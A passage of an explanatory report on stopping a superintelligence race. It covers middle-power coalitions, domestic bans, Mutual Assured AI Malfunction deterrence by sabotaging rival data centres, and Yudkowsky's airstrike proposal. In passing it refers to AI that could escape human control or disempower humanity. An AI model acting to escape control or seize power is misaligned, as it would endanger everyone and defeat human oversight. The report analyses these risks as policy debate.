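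Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside a shared inspection system and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, the members would together impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the trigger for each step in advance, so that the outsider knew what to expect and could not easily single out one member for revenge. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would allow them to claim a right of self-defence.

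The authors hope the superpowers would eventually join the coalition. Once it was large enough, the first to join would leave the other facing almost the whole world alone.

The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's GDP but have only about a tenth of its people, so the coalition would need India or several other large countries to meet the population requirement. It would also need Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state.

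Holding the members together would be harder still. Leicht considers the plan an honest account of what it would take, but he thinks members would have no graceful way to leave and would gain a lot by defecting. The United States could offer one member cheap access to its best AI, or a better trade deal, and then do the same with others. Some governments might prefer such a deal from the start. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a country commits fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access and security. The plan's supporters suggest heavy penalties for defectors, but these would have to be worse than anything Washington could threaten.

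The self-defence clause adds little restraint on the United States. Most of the likely members have no nuclear weapons, and Britain draws its nuclear missiles from a pool that the United States maintains. By the plan's own account, even total economic isolation may fail if a superpower believes it is close to superintelligence. The coalition would therefore have to form early, when most governments would see the least reason to take the risk.

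Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers let the United States build superintelligence but use their leverage to bargain over its design, so that it would refuse to be used to crush them. It is easier to imagine an American government agreeing to this than to a demand not to build superintelligence. The agreement would not help if nobody could control the system.

### Europe's attempt to trade with Iran

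Europe has tried once before to protect an agreement from the United States. In May 2018 Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran and began restoring sanctions, including those on foreign companies that did business there. Britain, France and Germany still supported the deal, and Iran expected trade in return for staying in it. The EU made it illegal for European companies to obey the American sanctions. Total, Siemens and Maersk wound down their Iranian business anyway, because losing the American market or access to dollars would have cost them far more.

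In January 2019 the three governments set up a company in Paris called INSTEX to let trade continue without money crossing between Europe and Iran. A European firm that bought Iranian goods would pay another European firm that had sold goods to Iran, and a sister company in Tehran would arrange matching payments between Iranian firms. The US Treasury warned INSTEX that it could lose access to the American financial system. The Europeans limited INSTEX to food, medicine and medical equipment, which the sanctions already officially allowed.

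INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. By then ten European countries were shareholders or about to become shareholders. They closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it. They had some justification, but INSTEX had never offered Iran the oil sales it wanted. EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019.

A coalition against superintelligence would have one advantage over INSTEX. European governments could not make Total invest in Iran, but the Dutch government can forbid ASML from exporting a machine and prosecute the company if it disobeys. But the governments behind INSTEX were defending a deal they had helped negotiate, on an issue they considered vital to their security, and they still chose a design that barely challenged American sanctions. An embargo on AI chips would be a far more hostile act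 than INSTEX, and it would have to last for years.

### Restraint from within

Nuclear weapons do not protect a government from its own courts. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that national defence depended on steel. Eight weeks later, on 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned them the same day. Probably no foreign government could have made him do so.

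Domestic law works in such cases because the people who would have to carry out the forbidden project live under it. An engineer or an executive can go to prison, a bank can refuse to lend, and a power company can obey an injunction. Enforcement doesn't require anyone to cross a border or predict whether another country would use its nuclear missiles.

No federal law currently forbids building superintelligence, so American courts have no ban to enforce. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. A company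 that broke the ban could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

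The White House took a different approach six days later, when six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers vaguely to future laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary. The accord might make the companies more careful, but it contains no limit that a court could enforce and does not restrict a president who wants a larger training run.

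The public is more cautious than its government. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this finding. But people sacrifice nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and some would change their answer if the president told them China was about to develop superintelligence first. Opponents of a moratorium already make that argument, pointing to the $53 billion that the Chinese company Alibaba is investing as it pursues superintelligence.

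### How long a domestic ban would last

Congress can repeal whatever it passes. In 1993 it banned research that could lead to new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons, partly because it feared that small weapons would be tempting to use. Congress lifted the ban in 2003 at the request of President George W. Bush. By early 2020 American submarines were carrying a new low-yield warhead. A ban on superintelligence would face stronger pressure for repeal, since its opponents would cite every advance in China as a reason to lift it.

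A statute is harder for a president to escape than a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, but he needed one to end the ban on low-yield weapons research.

A president could also break the law. In the 1980s Congress cut off money for the Contras, a rebel army in Nicaragua, and members of Ronald Reagan's staff secretly funded them with the proceeds of arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors later charged several officials, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people. A president who wanted a forbidden training run could promise to pardon the engineers, so the threat of a 20-year sentence would deter them much less. Congress could refuse to pay for the run, but an AI company might be able to fund it itself. But a giant data centre is much harder to hide than a bank transfer, so judges and voters would probably learn of the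 run while they could still stop it.

Companies could also move. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that developers can generally avoid a local ban by relocating, which is one reason the Sanders bill calls for international agreements. But an American developer would need a host country with enough chips and electricity, and Washington could use export rules to keep the best chips at home. A ban that the government wanted to enforce could therefore reach well beyond US borders.

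### Restraint within China

China has nothing comparable that could stop its leadership. Its courts answer to the Communist Party, and no opposition party can win control of the legislature. Chinese law can bind individuals, as it did in 2019 when a court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison for creating gene-edited babies. China has also required security reviews of many public AI services since 2023. But those rules do not limit the size of a training run, and no judge could use them against a project the Party leadership had ordered.

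China's leadership can stop a company faster than Congress could. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Public anger sometimes affects policy too. Protests against the zero-Covid policy in November 2022 probably hastened its end a few weeks later.

If Xi decided that superintelligence was too dangerous, Chinese laboratories would probably stop within days. They could start again just as quickly if he changed his mind, and Washington might not find out until the chips were already running. Repealing an American ban would at least require a public vote, which would give Beijing some warning.

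## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by sabotage

If neither trade pressure nor an American court stopped a forbidden training run in the United States, a rival could still try to sabotage it. The United States could do the same to China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that great powers will treat each other's most dangerous AI projects this way, and argues that the threat of sabotage could keep any of them from racing ahead. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

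The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff that rests on second-strike capability. Under MAIM, however, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before the project can succeed, instead of waiting for an attack. It needs neither a treaty nor a Security Council vote. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

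### Why a rival's success is frightening

Suppose American developers are a few months from superintelligence and Chinese developers are further behind. If the Americans keep control of the system, the US government gains something like an unlimited supply of scientists and weapons designers, and China's leaders can only hope it leaves them alone. If the Americans lose control, the system may threaten everyone, including China. Either outcome gives China's leaders a reason to stop the project, so they don't need to work out which is more likely. The same reasoning applies to Russia watching the United States, or to the United States watching China.

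American promises would not help much. Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS points out that a country with an overwhelming lead would no longer face the pressures that normally make governments keep their word. Washington could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but it might not want to limit its own options, and Beijing would struggle to verify that the AI would actually refuse.

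The fear depends more on the gap between the two countries than on how good the best AI is. Being three months behind would put China in little danger if three months made little difference. Hendrycks and Khoja think a three-month gap could matter enormously once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Years of progress might then fit into months, and a small head start could become decisive.

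Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would still have to make its inventions. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, would not automatically bring dominance. A government would first have to find uses for it that were worth the cost.

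China might attack even if Mazarr and CNAS are right, because a government acts on what it believes. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. It is unclear whether China's leaders believe this. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

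### Could an AI lead defeat nuclear retaliation?

China's leaders could probably accept a large American lead in AI if they were sure that their nuclear weapons would still protect them. James Fearon thinks the weapons would, because a disarming strike needs too many uncertain steps to succeed at once. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the main obstacle to such a strike has been its cost, and that AI could remove that obstacle.

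The argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always stay ahead. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, but only for the country with the best AI. That country might then afford enough satellites and underwater drones to follow every enemy submarine, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its first strike. It could also build missiles so accurate that small warheads would destroy a silo. Such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make a government less reluctant to order it.

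A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In Pimpale's example of a winning position, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale does expect parts to get much cheaper, since an instrument that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

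China would also respond. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that AI would help the side hiding its weapons as well as the side looking for them. For instance, a country could send out underwater drones that imitate its missile submarines. Any advantage might be brief, and neither side could easily tell who had it. This uncertainty could discourage a first strike, because the attacker could never be confident of finding all of the other side's weapons. But it could also drive both countries to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

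China would probably keep its ability to retaliate for some years after an American breakthrough, but its leaders might not feel able to wait. Pimpale notes that sabotage works only if it comes early, since by the time a lead is large, the AI that produced it already exists. A government worried about its nuclear weapons would have to attack while the threat to them was still only predicted. Its other options are to build more missiles, which helps for a while, or to negotiate a treaty, which the leading country has little reason to sign if only the weaker one benefits.

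### From spying to missiles

Under MAIM, states would follow what strategists call an escalation ladder, starting with small measures and moving to larger ones if those failed. They would spy on a rival's project, then secretly interfere with it. If that was not enough, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down, and each further step shows that the attacker is serious.

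Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make this less dangerous. States would discuss the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would accept inspections or other forms of transparency, so that a rival could tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only runs chatbots. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they seemed to be preparing for a race.

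These measures rest on a prediction that great powers will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival that gets close to superintelligence, and on a recommendation that they preserve this mutual vulnerability because it is the safest way forward. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred the two claims. A commenter who defended the paper under their article conceded that it could have been clearer.

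So far, little direct evidence supports MAIM as a prediction. Governments have spied on AI companies, and the United States has restricted chip exports, but neither amounts to a threat to destroy a project. In August 2026 CNAS was still urging American officials to hold an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That suggests Washington has no settled policy, at least in public, and a threat cannot deter anyone if nobody has made it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber forces already prepare for sabotage as part of their work. They also say that attitudes will change as the stakes become clear, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

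*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. In its simplest form the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. In the model, both countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth. This result supports the prediction more than the recommendation. Adding decisive new weapons or pre-emptive strikes reduced stability. Cooperation became more plausible only when the model included dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes control.

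Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares a US–China war that turns nuclear, a long joint slowdown under the threat of sabotage, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. People who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but those who think safety is fairly easy, or that a nuclear war would be much worse than American dominance, should prefer that China not resist the American race.

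Supporters and opponents of MAIM would give the US government nearly opposite advice. Supporters would leave AI projects open to attack and would not adopt the strongest available cybersecurity. This would let China see what American companies were doing, but presumably also make their models easier for others to steal. Opponents would protect the data centres and promise severe retaliation. Both groups could support research into verification, since a slowdown would not last long if either country suspected the other of a secret project.

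### What would trigger an attack

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear missile in flight. In what they call the salami-slicing problem, the United States could add a few more chips and train a slightly larger model every few months without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja do propose a red line, the intelligence recursion itself. They say rivals would clearly be entitled to interfere if thousands of AI systems in one country were designing their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last possible moment to react, because some people expect such a process to reach superintelligence within days or weeks. The line is also blurry, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and AI may take over a laboratory's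 work one task at a time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give the process months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO countries, who would presumably take more liberties if they knew nobody would ever shoot at them.

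These examples show that a vague threat can deter a dramatic act, such as taking down a power grid, which everybody would notice. They are less useful as a guide to gradual change. A government that watched AI take over 50 per cent of a laboratory's research, then 60, then 70, would have no obvious day on which to attack, and each delay would make the next one easier to justify.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries can see a chip factory far more easily than they can judge how independently an AI is working. But the world would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least wait longer for them. A deterrent with that red line would closely resemble the AI limits a treaty would set. If the parties had already agreed on a maximum size for training runs, and one of them announced that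 it would exceed it, nobody would need to argue about where the line was.

### What a rival can see

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. It surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, uses this episode to argue that counting chips and data centres is a poor guide to how close a country is to superintelligence. Progress also depends on better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

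Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new training method and do nothing until it was too late. Progress could be hard to track because it might come in sudden jumps, and the work might be spread across a dozen companies with many sites each. More spying would help, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival will see the spying as part of the race.

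This kind of uncertainty can be self-reinforcing. If China thinks the United States believes China is close, it may expect an attack and strike first. The United States can follow the same reasoning, which gives it a reason to hurry too.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but argue that the race is the cause. Two governments that feared each other's superintelligence and could not see each other's progress would be tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say transparency would weaken that temptation, and the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to agree to transparency. MIRI finds this circular because a state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to attack if its rival crosses the line, but it cannot make that threat convincingly until inspections let it see whether the rival has crossed it.

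Hendrycks and Khoja's reply seems right but incomplete. Poor intelligence would be dangerous in any race, but officials who have planned for years to attack data centres, and have told the public such attacks are legitimate, will probably need less evidence before ordering one.

An open violation avoids most of the problem, because the violator has announced the project. China would still have to guess how powerful the finished model would be and whether there was a second site, but there would be little risk of it attacking a project that did not exist. The objections about red lines and observability are therefore much more serious when MAIM is used to police AI development in general than when it is used to enforce an agreed limit that someone has openly broken. The remaining questions are whether sabotage would work and how the violator would respond.

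### Bunkers and backups

Hendrycks and Khoja think that burying data centres or dispersing a training run would be very difficult at the frontier, where projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off a lot of heat. A government that tried would have to spend time and money on protection instead of research, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked. It would also reveal its intentions to rivals, who could then consider stronger measures.

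The last part of this answer implies that a government must leave its data centres exposed to show that it isn't seeking dominance, since protecting them would count as evidence that it is. But many governments would protect an expensive national project simply because criminals or terrorists might attack it. The United States and China might each mistake the other's ordinary caution for preparation for a race.

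Sabotage might only delay even a fairly exposed project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. An operator who notices an attack on AI hardware can switch off the remaining machines, and the developer can resume from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises that David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI analysis, had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but neither stopped the other, even with physical strikes.

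Delaney is somewhat more optimistic about what an attacker could achieve. China might be able to make the US government doubt whether its own models were safe to use. A general who suspected that a rival had tampered with an AI would hesitate to give that AI control of anything important. China might not even need to tamper with the models if it could persuade Washington that it had.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, assessed MAIM in the month that MAIM appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its objection that a country has little to lose by defying the threat. The country loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is successfully attacked, but if it carries on, the attack might fail or never come. Iklé's restorative measures were weak deterrents for much the same reason.

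The two losses are not quite equal, because a government that stops early saves the money it would have spent on the run and keeps its chips for other work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project completely. If rivals attacked only the most dangerous kinds of research, a developer might choose safer methods, and having to defend itself would slow it down. This is a sensible reply if the aim is to reduce the risk of a race, but less so if the aim is to enforce a ban, because a violator could still build superintelligence, even if it took a year longer.

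Mazarr also points out that a country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks may be able to prevent the attack. The threat of sabotage could therefore encourage a government to hurry, especially if it thought it was already close.

MIRI argues that the attacker would probably have to threaten more harm than the loss of the project to frighten its rival enough. Deterrence theorists would call sabotage of a training run denial, because it works by making the project fail. If sabotage can only delay the run, the attacker has to add punishment by attacking power grids or other targets outside AI, which brings the two sides much closer to war.

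### Who would be deterring whom

The United States might threaten to retaliate against sabotage, which would deter China instead. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They doubt that China would risk such a response by launching a cyberattack, let alone by firing missiles at Tennessee. Its leaders might rather risk American dominance in a few years than nuclear war now.

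According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND commentary warned that both countries would watch each other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and might end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so.

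Hendrycks and Khoja reject the word "coercive", which Rehman and colleagues applied to MAIM. They see a country that sabotages another's bid for total dominance as defending itself against an aggressor. They expect escalation whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and think a known escalation ladder gives governments options short of preventive war. Without one, Russia, which has little AI of its own, might see a full attack as its only option.

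The claim of self-defence might matter to lawyers and allies, but it would do little to calm the country under attack. Washington would be unlikely to accept that a Chinese strike on an American data centre was defensive, however sincerely Beijing believed it. The escalation ladder is the stronger part of the reply, because two governments that had discussed in advance what a limited attack looked like would be less likely to misread one. But the limited attacks that nuclear-armed states have absorbed so far had much smaller aims than a MAIM strike would.

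Delaney expects China to escalate slowly, starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time for negotiation but also for the United States to repair the damage and strengthen its defences. Escalating faster is riskier but more likely to stop the run. If the run lasts only three months, an attacker may not be able to escalate slowly enough to be safe and still stop it in time.

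### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has tried to put numbers on all this, taking the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He breaks the prediction into three premises and gives each a probability:

1. China expects superintelligence in American hands alone to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China attacks, and the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
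3. If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

By Delaney's figures, there is a 42 per cent chance that China attacks effectively, and in 40 per cent of those cases the United States does not back down, so the chance of both is 17 per cent. Not all of these cases would lead to war, let alone nuclear war, but there are two of them for every three in which MAIM works.

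Delaney multiplies the probabilities on the assumption that the premises are largely independent. But he also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the premises are not independent. This does not matter if 60 per cent is the chance that the United States would yield after an attack, because that figure already accounts for the dependence. If it is instead the chance, estimated before anyone knows whether China will attack, that the United States is the kind of opponent that would yield, then the combined probability depends on how well China can judge its opponent.

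Suppose China can judge fairly well whether the United States would yield, and attacks 80 per cent of the time when it would and 30 per cent of the time when it would not. China still attacks 60 per cent of the time on average, as Delaney assumes, but the chance of success rises to 34 per cent because more of its attacks come when the United States would yield.

China could instead be more likely to attack when the United States would not yield, because China would be most frightened when superintelligence looked most powerful, which is also when Washington would least want to give it up. If China attacked 40 per cent of the time when the United States would yield and 90 per cent of the time when it would not, the overall chance of an attack would again be 60 per cent. But the chance of success would fall to 17 per cent, and defiance would become the more likely result of an attack.

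| How China's decision relates to American resolve | China attacks, US yields | China attacks, US defies it | No effective attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No relation (Delaney's assumption) | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| China attacks mostly when the US would yield | 34% | 8% | 58% |
| China attacks mostly when the US would not yield | 17% | 25% | 58% |

With the same three starting numbers, the chance of success could be anywhere from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on how the three are related. The second row assumes that China can read American intentions. Delaney notes that Washington may in turn dismiss Chinese threats, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. The third row seems at least as plausible if both governments believe that superintelligence will decide which of them dominates the other.

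The true chance that MAIM restrains the United States could also be noticeably higher than 25 per cent. Delaney describes that figure as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, whether or not the United States then gives in, so by his definitions the chance of such a delay is 42 per cent. None of his figures covers the case where deterrence works perfectly and the United States, expecting sabotage, never starts to race. Delaney mentions this possibility, but it fails his second premise because it involves no attack.

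A treaty would probably further raise the odds that the United States would yield. Delaney thinks it might yield partly because China could offer to stop its own AI development in return. If both countries were already under an agreed limit and China was keeping to it, Washington could return to compliance without handing China the lead. Yielding would be much harder if China were sabotaging American projects while expanding its own.

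### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout," published in April 2026, is one of two RAND strategies meant to make attacks on AI projects unnecessary, or at least unrewarding. Mueller also co-wrote the 2025 commentary on MAIM. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under the AI version, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever new weapons an adversary's AI produced. The goal is to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, however fast AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

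Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, does more to reassure the other side. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would keep watching each other closely, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. It would also disperse and protect its data centres, and prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, which Mazarr thinks are more likely than sudden conquest.

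Each strategy depends on a different guess about how superintelligence will arrive. If it comes gradually and never gives one country an overwhelming lead, resilience looks much safer than MAIM, since neither government would have a good reason to attack or expect an attack to achieve much. If it comes through a sudden jump, the defences of the country left behind might be useless. Mazarr admits that merely believing in a sudden jump could lead governments to act rashly, although he sees little sign that either government believes in one yet.

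Resilience also makes a limit harder to enforce, and Mazarr's promise not to attack AI projects would rule out force altogether. That may be worth accepting if the main danger is a war between the United States and China. But resilience would do little for countries that wanted a ban because they expected superintelligence to escape human control, since protecting a data centre from outsiders does not make the AI inside any safer.

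## The proposal to strike data centres even in nuclear-armed states

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in TIME in March 2023 that countries should ban large AI training runs everywhere and enforce the ban with airstrikes if necessary. Mazarr, by contrast, would have governments promise not to attack AI projects. Yudkowsky's proposal also differs from MAIM in that the countries enforcing the rule would obey it themselves.

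### What Yudkowsky proposed

The article appeared on the same day as an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that learning to build one safely could take 30 years or more. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would agree to cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improved.

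A few lines about enforcement drew most of the attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of AI chips, the members should fear a violation more than a war and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of such an exchange if stopping large training runs required it.

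Vice's headline, "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI", fairly summarised that ranking. But some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, so two days after the article appeared he clarified that the strike would use conventional weapons. He said members should carry it out even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He was asking them to accept the risk that the other country would start a nuclear war, but he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

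Yudkowsky also wanted the members to announce all of this well in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China came to believe that large training runs could wipe out humanity, and Russia began building a site for one. He thought the three countries would bomb it even if they knew that Russia would answer with nuclear weapons, so it would be very dangerous for Russia to expect them to back down. He added that this would be true even if the three countries were wrong about AI, because they would act on what they believed.

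Yudkowsky agreed with critics that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he called a threat to strike a non-signatory extraordinary. But he thought a plan that needed every country's consent would be impossible. He cited Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent. That precedent is weak because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Yudkowsky had spent twenty years trying to find other options. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and he now expected everyone to die.

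### The version in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made a similar proposal in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, they imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia have started to take the danger seriously, but another nuclear power thinks advanced AI will make everyone rich and starts building a data centre. The four countries tell it that the data centre frightens them and ask it to stop. If it goes ahead, they destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if it threatens nuclear retaliation. They also offer to let it join the treaty, with the same rights and monitoring as everyone else.

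According to the book, the warning is "not a threat to force compliance", because the four countries would be acting out of terror for their own lives. That might affect how diplomats phrased the warning, but the country receiving it would still have to stop or be bombed. The offer of equal terms is more useful, because the country would lose less by giving in.

The book also proposes making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Nobody would believe a threat to risk nuclear war over nine chips, so the threat to strike could work only for much larger sites.

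*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement on the book's website, says governments should avoid force if possible and make very clear when they would use it, so that nobody miscalculates. It also argues that few countries would defect, since a leader who understood the danger would not want superintelligence either. It suggests that people who worry about defectors are picturing a government that sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The supplement cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the unusual part of the proposal is the willingness to attack a country that can.

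Even sympathetic readers hesitate over the proposal. Mowshowitz agrees that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but he is not yet convinced that a ban is the only way to prevent this. He wants governments to start building the ability to negotiate and enforce a ban in case they need one.

In 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, people argued again about whether the TIME article had encouraged violence. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated the question with John Alioto, an AI engineer who thought it had. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that the force behind a treaty is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", which makes it very different from an individual's outburst. This is a good answer to the charge that he was inciting individuals, but it leaves open whether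 states should do what he proposes.

### Would a nuclear power give in?

Soon after the TIME article, one critic imagined the roles reversed. In this scenario, Xi Jinping announces that AI threatens human survival and says China will bomb the data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1 per cent. American officials would suspect a bluff, and would expect giving in to bring more ultimatums from China and others. They would probably speed up AI research and start hiding data centres. After six months, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

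The critic called this nuclear blackmail. The threatened bombs are conventional, but the threat depends on both sides' fear of the nuclear war that might follow.

Political scientists use the word "compellence", as opposed to deterrence, for a threat meant to make someone change what they are already doing. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) reviews a book by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that examined 210 compellent threats of military force made between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states got what they demanded without fighting 20 per cent of the time, and other states 32 per cent of the time. Having nuclear weapons did not help even when the target had none, since the success rate in those cases was 16 per cent.

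All of these rates are far above 1 per cent, but they provide little evidence about threats against a great power. The nuclear-armed states had only ten successes. One was the return of Haiti's elected president in 1994, and three came from a single confrontation with Serbia, which appears in the data once for each of the three countries that made the threat.

*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) covers only compellent threats to use nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser found ten since 1945 and judged that three had plausibly worked. One was against Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Another was the Soviet threat that brought China to border talks in 1969. The third was in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear missiles from Cuba.

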